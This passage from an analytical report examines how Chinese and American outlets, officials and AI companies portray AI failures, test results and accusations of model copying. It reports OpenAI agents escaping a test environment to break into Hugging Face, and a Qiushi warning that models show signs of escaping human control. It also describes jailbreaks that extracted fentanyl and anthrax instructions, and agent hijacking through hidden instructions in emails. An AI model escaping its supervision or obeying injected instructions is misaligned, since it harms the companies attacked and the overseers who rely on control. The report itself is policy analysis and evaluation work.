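Eleven weeks later, *Qiushi* addressed the subject that Yuyuan Tantian had skipped. Qing Yuan groups the difficulties of governing AI into four kinds: the speed of the technology, risks that cross borders, the gap between rich and poor countries, and differences over ethics. The cross-border risks include faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing ends that passage with a sentence that drew attention abroad, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

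Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The idea was not new in China when the party's theory journal printed it in November. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects earlier warnings. In 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Yao called for attention to "existential risks" and predicted that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had earlier told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

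The strength of the language depends partly on translation. Qing's term is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which jacquesthibs translates as "intelligence explosion" while noting that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst". In the technical sense, an intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, whereas a burst could just mean a period of fast progress. Earlier in the essay, Qing writes that advanced agents show signs of "continuous self-evolution" and that older assessment methods cannot predict the limits of their abilities, which supports the stronger reading.

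It is harder to tell whether the sentence signals a change of policy. It has no counterpart in Zhong's July commentary, so it is not part of the wording that both writers seem to have taken from Xi, and jacquesthibs reports that some may read it as the journal's own view. But its inclusion was deliberate. On 27 November the journal's website republished the first part of the essay as a separate article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), and kept the warning. The editors dropped a later passage criticising Washington, in which Qing accuses "individual countries" of treating AI as a security matter, imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. They linked to the full text, so the cut may only have been for length.

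Qing's essay mentions human survival, but its remedies are mild, and it does not call for slower development. It recommends shared tools for detecting risks, flexible rules that respect each country's choices, and cooperation that starts with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Chinese developers talk openly about AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If the essay's warning becomes policy, the first evidence should be a binding rule for such companies or a leader's speech that repeats its wording.

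Qing assigns little blame in the warning and names no model, company or country that has let a system escape. An American official could sign it, at least up to the paragraph about export controls. Four months earlier, Zhong had named OpenAI, compared its agents to an examinee who bursts out of the hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers, and presented the breach as proof that America's market-led approach lets AI "derail". Zhong's account was mostly accurate and took loss of control seriously, but it was still an argument about the United States.

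### Arguments that recur

Zhong's charge that market forces make American AI unsafe usually comes with a second charge, that it is unsafe because it is closed. The best argument for the second is that outsiders cannot examine a closed model, so they depend for evidence on a company that has reasons to delay releasing it, as the public did for almost six weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The main reply is that publishing the model's weights would not have prevented the attack. The agents escaped through faults in a test environment and in its supervision, and an open-weight model in the same environment could have done the same. OpenAI could also restrict access to its research model afterwards, which nobody can do with a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The breach also involved only one company, so it is weak evidence about the American system as a whole.

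After the breach, Zhou Hongyi made a practical argument for openness, that a hospital or bank running a model on its own machines keeps control of its data and rules, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. Some of the enthusiasm for open models has little to do with safety. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), contrasts China's open-weight route with the closed American one mainly on cost. He writes that Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 are free to download and cost a fraction as much to run as comparable closed American models. Yuyuan Tantian's phrase "closed-source America" was already a simplification when it was used. Zhou Li concedes that Meta released an open-weight model in August, and She's column lists OpenAI and Google among the eventual signatories of the open letter.

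One objection to the openness argument is that criminals can use open-weight models too, and developers cannot monitor what they do with them. China Media Project quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as finding open-source models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse". *Qiushi* now makes part of the same point, since Qing blames criminals with open-source tools for mass-producing fakes. Downloading a model also does not make it transparent. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them built on top of Chinese ones, and found official Chinese narratives in all of them. Versions that developers had altered to remove censorship still gave guided answers. If skilled developers cannot find and remove a political slant, they cannot count on finding a hidden flaw.

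A third argument is that American talk of safety is a cover for containing China. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025), a column by a senior editor at the People's Daily, compares the current restrictions to CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments kept advanced technology from socialist countries. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to control the pace of frontier development, Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) described it as a "Cold War script" aimed at Chinese AI. This suspicion draws on evidence as well as nationalism. Anthropic published a paper advising Washington to slow China down, and the New York Times reportedly found that Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models, which are their cheapest competitors.

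In an earlier Global Times column on another Anthropic appeal for a slowdown, *AI巨头喊“刹车”,小心被算计* ("When AI giants shout 'brake', beware of being played"), Chen Jing pointed out that the company had confidentially filed to go public three days before. He also called the fear that AI threatens human survival absurd. The timing is a reasonable ground for suspecting Anthropic's motives, but it is no evidence about whether the risk is real. By November *Qiushi* was warning of the danger that Chen had ridiculed, which makes it awkward to dismiss the subject as an American invention.

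Chinese institutions also use the language of safety for their own purposes. In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the greatest risk of AI?"), an essay from Tsinghua University, Dong Ting applies the same analysis to the United States, Europe and China. Dong argues that American talk of existential risk makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an indispensable partner in controlling it, that Europe's stress on ethics suits its experience as a regulator, and that China's phrase "global public good" challenges Western dominance. China Media Project found a blunter example in an expert commentary that accompanied a Chinese AI safety framework, which said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad.

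Russian state outlets such as RT can use an American failure against the United States, as the Global Times does. But they cannot offer a domestic product as the safe alternative, which was the appeal of the GLM-5.2 story, because Russia has no model that competes with the leading American and Chinese ones. There is too little evidence of how Russian outlets cover AI failures to take the comparison further.

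### Failures at home

Chinese journalists do report some domestic failures. In late 2025 a self-driving test car ran over two pedestrians on a city street in Hunan province, and news reports named the operator and suggested a cause. The operator was Hello, a bike-sharing company that had moved into self-driving cars that June and planned to have 70,000 on the road by 2027. Industry insiders told Caixin, a business news group, that this was China's first serious self-driving accident. The news site Jiemian reported that another of the company's cars had been in a collision two weeks earlier, and quoted an insider who doubted that a company could gather enough road data for safe driving "in just six months". China Media Project, which recounts the case, does not mention any of the coverage being removed.

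The accident was also unusually hard to hide because it happened on a public street in front of witnesses. It was fairly safe to report because Hello is a newcomer to the industry, not one of the national champions whose models Beijing promotes abroad.

Failures of Chinese models get less publicity. DeepSeek disclosed in its technical papers that its model was up to three times as vulnerable to "jailbreaking", or tricks that make a model give answers it should refuse, as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The company said a separate risk control system dealt with the problem. Researchers at China Media Project, a foreign-based group writing in English, then tried an old trick on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, and obtained instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax within about five minutes. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave similar answers. The researchers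 published no success rates, and both models are now old, so the tests show a weakness at the time, not a lasting gap with American models. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing an unflattering number, although it did so deep in a technical document.

A third case comes from *Qiushi* itself, where Qing writes that in 2026 flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that conflicting national rules on what to report, and when, delayed the response. The complaint about reporting rules is sensible, and the essay is itself an example of incomplete reporting because it does not name the models or their developers. Many of the most widely used open-weight models are Chinese, so some of the flawed ones may have been too, but the essay gives readers no way to find out.

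Three cases are too few to show how censors handle AI failures in general, but the state does plan to manage public reaction to them. Colville and colleagues describe a policy of using AI to monitor and influence public opinion during "sudden-breaking incidents". They also found that several Chinese models were easier to jailbreak in English than in Chinese. Foreign users may therefore encounter some of the worst failures before Chinese users do, which would give editors in Beijing one less reason to cover them.

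## How American officials and AI companies present Chinese AI

The American government tests Chinese AI models and publishes the results, so its warnings rest on better evidence than most Chinese commentary on American AI. But officials and companies often draw conclusions that the tests cannot support. When they call a Chinese model dangerous, they may mean that it puts its own users at risk, that criminals can use it against other people, or that its success strengthens a rival state. Tests can show how easily attackers can hijack a model or how well the model writes attack code, but not what China's government intends to do with AI.

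### The DeepSeek evaluation

Most of the tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI out of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI.

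CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

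The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI used R1-0528 for these comparisons because it was DeepSeek's most secure model, so the choice did not exaggerate the gap. DeepSeek has itself acknowledged that its model was easier to jailbreak than its competitors', which is consistent with CAISI's results.

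Other NIST findings are weaker than their headings suggest. The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones relies on a single American model, which matched DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, when R1 came out, but from a low starting point. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST reports no equivalent test of whether American models repeat US government narratives, so the result shows a slant towards Beijing but not which country's models are more neutral overall.

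One criticism of CAISI's method is that it tests American and Chinese models differently. According to a later CAISI report, it uses American models through their developers' cloud services but downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. CAISI warns that testing through the Chinese companies' services might produce different results, especially on safeguards. DeepSeek, for example, has said that a separate risk control system protects its service. CAISI's method is therefore more informative for a hospital that wants to run DeepSeek on its own machines than for someone chatting on DeepSeek's website. The fairest comparison is probably with gpt-oss, the only American model in the group with open weights.

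The criticism of motive applies mainly to Lutnick. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, but Lutnick's conclusion covers every model made outside the United States, including those of American allies. He also promised to keep America in the lead. The evaluation was useful to a department that wants American AI to win customers, which is a reason to read the press release sceptically. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and others can download the same models and repeat the public tests.

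### Newer models, mixed results

By 2026 CAISI's findings no longer matched Lutnick's description of China as "trailing far behind". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. The table gives some of its scores, in percent, beside those of three American models. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack. CTF Archive consists of hacking puzzles, and PortBench tests how well a model rewrites programs in another programming language. The last two tests cover science knowledge and school-level competition mathematics.

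| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

CAISI seems to have tried to be fair to GLM-5.2. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, without which scores were 5–10% lower. It also reproduced two of the company's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

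CAISI estimates how far behind a model is by combining the benchmarks on one scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A lead that size would raise an even chance of success to about 91%. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result of CAISI's April test of another Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own hacking tasks and put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind. A lag of four to eight months means Chinese AI is still behind, but not by enough to call it feeble.

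CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. A criminal choosing a model would have to compare GLM-5.2 with American models that may refuse to help. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose. This lack of refusals also made it useful to Hugging Face's investigators. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether. This is equally true of American open-weight models.

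GLM-5.2 did well on hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it, although an automated search for tailored attacks defeated it sooner than it defeated the closed American models. American commentators had been quoting the "12 times" result from the earlier DeepSeek evaluation. *Red Lines* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, repeated that result in June 2026, the month GLM-5.2 was released. The figure is still accurate for the DeepSeek models of 2025, but it no longer describes Chinese AI in general.

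Censorship also varies more than the DeepSeek headline implied. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American business using it in English would therefore encounter much less censorship than someone using it in Chinese.

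CAISI tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, with its British counterpart, UK AISI. A joint test is harder to dismiss as American salesmanship, though Britain is hardly neutral. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of browser attack, which lets the attacker run any code they choose. The best American models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. Kimi K3 did better in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten tries. The network had no defenders and a deliberately planted way in, so that one success shows a threat to small, badly protected firms but not to a well-run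 bank.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai, warned about the next Chinese model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never bypassed Claude's. Anthropic sells Claude and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, but CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, so the evidence of its capability does not come only from Anthropic. The phrase about safeguards leaves out some of what Z.ai did. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai published the model's hacking scores and withheld the weights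 for two weeks while vetted security partners examined it. That delay gives defenders a small head start but does not restrain attackers once the weights are released.

In 2025, officials presented Chinese models as dangerous because they were weak, but a year later the complaint was that they were strong. Both can be true, because an easily hijacked model endangers its users and a skilled one endangers everyone else. But a speaker who says only that "Chinese AI is dangerous" can cite either weakness or strength as evidence, so no test result could count against the claim.

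### The race and the companies that cite it

American companies rarely rely on test results alone when they lobby. They also argue that the United States is in a race with China and that the policies they want will help America win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument back before 2025, to opponents of a California bill on safety testing who warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the opponents' website. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

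OpenAI's response to the government's consultation on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, according to Transformer. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for government offices and loosen copyright rules on training data. Looser copyright rules would save an AI company money regardless of what China did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz later launched a campaign fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. A Meta-funded group ran advertisements on the same theme.

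American officials and AI companies cite the race with China to support opposing policies. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the view in Washington as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Dario Amodei of Anthropic uses the race to argue for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. The Biden administration restricted exports to stay ahead, while David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's success proved that Trump was right to scrap Biden's AI rules. If the same rivalry can justify both a restriction and its removal, it cannot be the reason to prefer either. A company's line of business is usually a better guide to which one it supports.

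Transformer also argues that the race account is wrong about China. In the usual American version, both countries are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Yet China's main strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The country's economic planning agency has compared AI to steam engines and electricity. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state programme to reach AGI would need to do. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the Chinese term is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI" than to the more ambitious "AGI".

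This is good evidence against the idea of a Chinese government crash programme. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI. Transformer counters that these companies spend far less than American firms, and puts Zhipu's fundraising at about $2 billion. But investors may be closing that gap. CAISI recorded that Zhipu's market value rose about tenfold between January and July 2026, to $65 billion, and that the company planned a second share listing to raise more. *Qiushi*'s November warning about an "intelligence explosion" shows that the party's theorists now discuss the subject, but it isn't evidence of a plan to get there first.

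The security case for concern about Chinese AI doesn't depend on a race to AGI. *Red Lines* calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American national security, and counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems have formidable skills in coding, reasoning and acting as agents. The review by He and Heeks cites work on the Chinese army's move towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare", and notes that some critics of the cold-war narrative accept that it comes partly from genuine security concerns. Together with CAISI's results on attack code, this is a good reason to watch Chinese models closely, but it does not show that Beijing directs those models against Americans. Some of the critics in the review also urge caution because American officials in the Cold War based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed.

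### Whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, the debate turned to whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese open-weight models. On 12 July, the researcher Nathan Lambert warned in *6 months to live for open models* that this threat to open models was more serious than earlier ones because the government was already testing new forms of control on closed models. That month, a senior White House official did not rule out executive action on open-source AI over concerns about China, Semafor reported. In the same briefing, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, talked about strengthening American open-source developers.

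The pressure came partly from industry. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, according to Lawfare. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, found that nobody admitted to leading the campaign, and that even the China hawks in the administration had not asked for a full ban. Some supporters of open models suspected that the campaign was led by the loose network of AI safety advocates who worry about existential risk. Anthropic was the most notable AI company not to sign the open letter supporting open weights. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic has not called for a ban. The company regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and wants narrower restrictions on the rest. It is unclear how many models would avoid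 those restrictions, since the industry expects open models in general to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The administration may not need a formal ban to drive Chinese models out. Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan in the White House and now works for OpenAI, predicted that it would end up creating "regulatory risk" around them. Companies would then avoid them for fear of trouble later. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official publicly attacked Ball's views on regulation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objected that the tactic would be protectionism without the usual burden of proof. A government that accuses foreigners of dumping goods below cost normally has to show underpricing and harm to domestic producers. That accusation would be hard to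 sustain here, because a company that gives its model away has no obvious way to raise the price later and recover its losses.

Start-ups that build products on free models would bear much of the cost of any restriction, while OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their cheapest competition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has his own commercial reason to oppose limits, because people need chips to run open models wherever the models come from. An American ban would do little to prevent attacks, since foreign criminals would download the weights elsewhere. It would do more to protect American users from hijacked agents or hidden flaws, but a rule based on test results would do that better than one based on nationality. GLM-5.2, for example, would pass some hijacking tests that DeepSeek's older models failed.

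In August, officials were considering whether to include open models in the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing new AI before release, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Such a scheme could apply the same tests to American and Chinese models, but Chinese developers would have little reason to volunteer.

### What the White House said about American failures

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the White House said little. An official told Reuters two days later that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). When reporters asked Trump about controls on AI the following week, with Huang in the room, he answered that whoever "wins with AI" would win. The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI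 Controls* reports that he said he knew many of the people involved and did not want to "restrict them from doing great work here".

The government did have a policy under way. An executive order in early June had set up the voluntary scheme, under which officials may examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration had finished the framework on time but had not disclosed its contents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent edits. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the final text had no process for reporting incidents to the public. A White House official replied that work with industry on the framework was continuing. By then, OpenAI's agents had caused a further intrusion in Germany. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026),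 published by the news site CyberScoop, reported that Trump and his officials were still answering calls for regulation by warning of Chinese dominance.

Lutnick blamed "foreign AI" for the weaknesses of one developer, DeepSeek, while Trump drew no conclusion about American AI from OpenAI's failure. Yet OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, whereas CAISI's findings about DeepSeek came from simulations in which nobody was hurt. Trump treated the American companies as people he knew and took the importance of AI as a reason to leave its developers alone. Lutnick had warned against using foreign models at all. *Qiushi*'s website also generalized from one company to a country in July, when it used the Hugging Face breach as proof that the American system fails.

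The administration can act quickly against an American developer when it suspects a Chinese connection. On 12 June it imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after suspicions arose that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic then took both models offline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI's breach in July led to a briefing and a promise to monitor.

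Some of this difference is reasonable, because American officials can summon OpenAI's executives but have no similar power over Z.ai or the weights it has already released. However, access to these executives informs only the government. According to NIST, CAISI has published practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. This guidance is relevant to the Hugging Face breach, which began in an evaluation, but it does not require developers to tell the public when something goes wrong.

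## Accusations of model copying and AI-run hacking, and the evidence for them

In November 2025, Anthropic accused hackers working for the Chinese state of using Claude to spy. Between February and September 2026, American companies and then the American government accused a growing list of Chinese developers of copying models by distillation. Much of this may well be true, but the accusers hold most of the evidence and benefit if people believe them. For example, Anthropic's finding that Chinese companies copied Claude rests on its own customer records, so outsiders cannot repeat it the way they can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's tests.

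### From customer records to a named culprit

A company that serves a model over the internet sees each customer's account details and payment method, the network address, timing and text of their requests, and the model's answers. To accuse a competitor of copying, it has to work out from those records who sent the requests and why.

Anthropic first groups accounts that seem to belong to one customer. The accounts described in its 23 February post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. The company then judges what the customer wants. One request for a careful data analysis looks like ordinary office work, but if hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations that all exercise the same narrow skill, somebody is probably collecting training data. This inference is reasonable but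 can be wrong, since a firm that tests AI models for a living might produce similar traffic.

Identifying the customer is harder because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese buyers go through resellers that run networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the customers through network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had noticed the same people.

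The provider's records show what somebody collected, but not what went into a Chinese model's training, which is recorded on the Chinese developer's servers. They also cannot show whether a government knew. Providers also miss some misuse. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee in April that the leading American companies monitor for it "with mixed success", partly because strict checks make their products harder to use.

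Intelligence agencies can fill some of the gaps by comparing the records of several providers, intercepting messages or recruiting somebody inside the accused company. But secrecy usually keeps them from publishing what they find. Outsiders can compare an accusation with public release dates and, if the accused model has open weights, examine the model itself. A model calling itself Claude is little proof of copying, because the web contains a lot of text written by Claude, which a developer could collect without opening an account.

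### What the companies alleged

OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the answers automatically. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called this the Chinese Communist Party's "steal, copy, and kill" playbook. Microsoft's researchers had already seen people allegedly tied to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google has reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

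Anthropic published more than either. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them with "high confidence" to three Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies on political subjects | Request data traced to specific researchers |
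| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. The case against MiniMax is the strongest because Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The quick switch, the volume of exchanges and the later product launch are together fairly good circumstantial evidence of training, although an ordinary customer might also switch quickly.

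Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but its post mostly describes the evidence instead of providing it. The post contains no account records and only one sample prompt, which Anthropic says approximates the real ones. It also does not explain how the company separated the developers' requests from those of the resellers' other customers, and the totals depend on that separation. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so some people outside the company could check parts of the claim, but the public and the accused could not.

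In June Anthropic accused Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The number of exchanges is well over the February total.

### Kratsios's charge against Moonshot

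The US government joined the accusations gradually. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered an April memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, who argued that distilled models might not keep their abilities as American defences improved. In the memo, he promised that officials would share information about distillation attempts with American companies, according to the trade magazine Security Management. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

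On 22 July, within a week of the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, Kratsios wrote on X that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop the model. He said Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers and an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* found no account of how the government knew. His description of the internal platform suggests, but does not establish, that the government had a source beyond Anthropic's logs, because a provider sees incoming requests and can only guess at the software that sent them.

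Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's questions, but its employee Randy Xian replied with a joke on X. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted the joke alongside researchers who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

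The joke's argument about timing is weaker than it sounds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already shut off access to Fable 5 once, after the export restrictions of 12 June. Some people were therefore using the model more than a month before Kimi K3 came out, and Xian may have counted from the day access returned. A developer can also add another model's answers in the last stages of training instead of building a whole model from them, and MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests how fast a company can start collecting them. The timing does make it unlikely that Kimi K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, but it isn't evidence for or against copying from older Claude models, which Moonshot had allegedly been using well before February.

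The accusation was already being treated as fact elsewhere. The OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the claims to the US government but then adds that these actions "constitute intellectual property theft". Software generated that sentence, and the OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's text as its official view. But anyone who uses the database to count incidents will include this one.

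### The September advisory

The fullest public version of the American case is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies put the total at "billions of tokens" (words or pieces of words) across "millions" of exchanges since at least late 2024. They describe the resellers, the subscriptions bought in bulk and shared by teams of developers, and the automatic switch to another route when a provider blocked one.

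For each company, the agencies list the American models it allegedly distilled and the skills it sought. They publish no account records or traffic samples to support the lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The lists are specific enough to check, however, and part of the claim about DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. Both came out after the stated period, and neither can have helped train the original R1, which the agencies themselves date to early 2025.

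The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, since DeepSeek kept updating it, but then the dates are wrong. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available throughout, and Microsoft's observations date from 2024. But it suggests that nobody checked the list against public release dates before three agencies put their names to it, which is a reason for caution about the entries that outsiders cannot check.

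One of the 18 entries on the Moonshot list is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it, so its presence among "malicious" activities is hard to explain.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is a poor guide to how much the companies depended on what they collected. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, and a few billion tokens of Claude's answers would be a tiny share of that. But a small set of worked solutions to hard problems can improve a model a great deal in the final stages of training. Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions on the Chinese developers, concedes that the gain from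 any one campaign is difficult to measure from outside.

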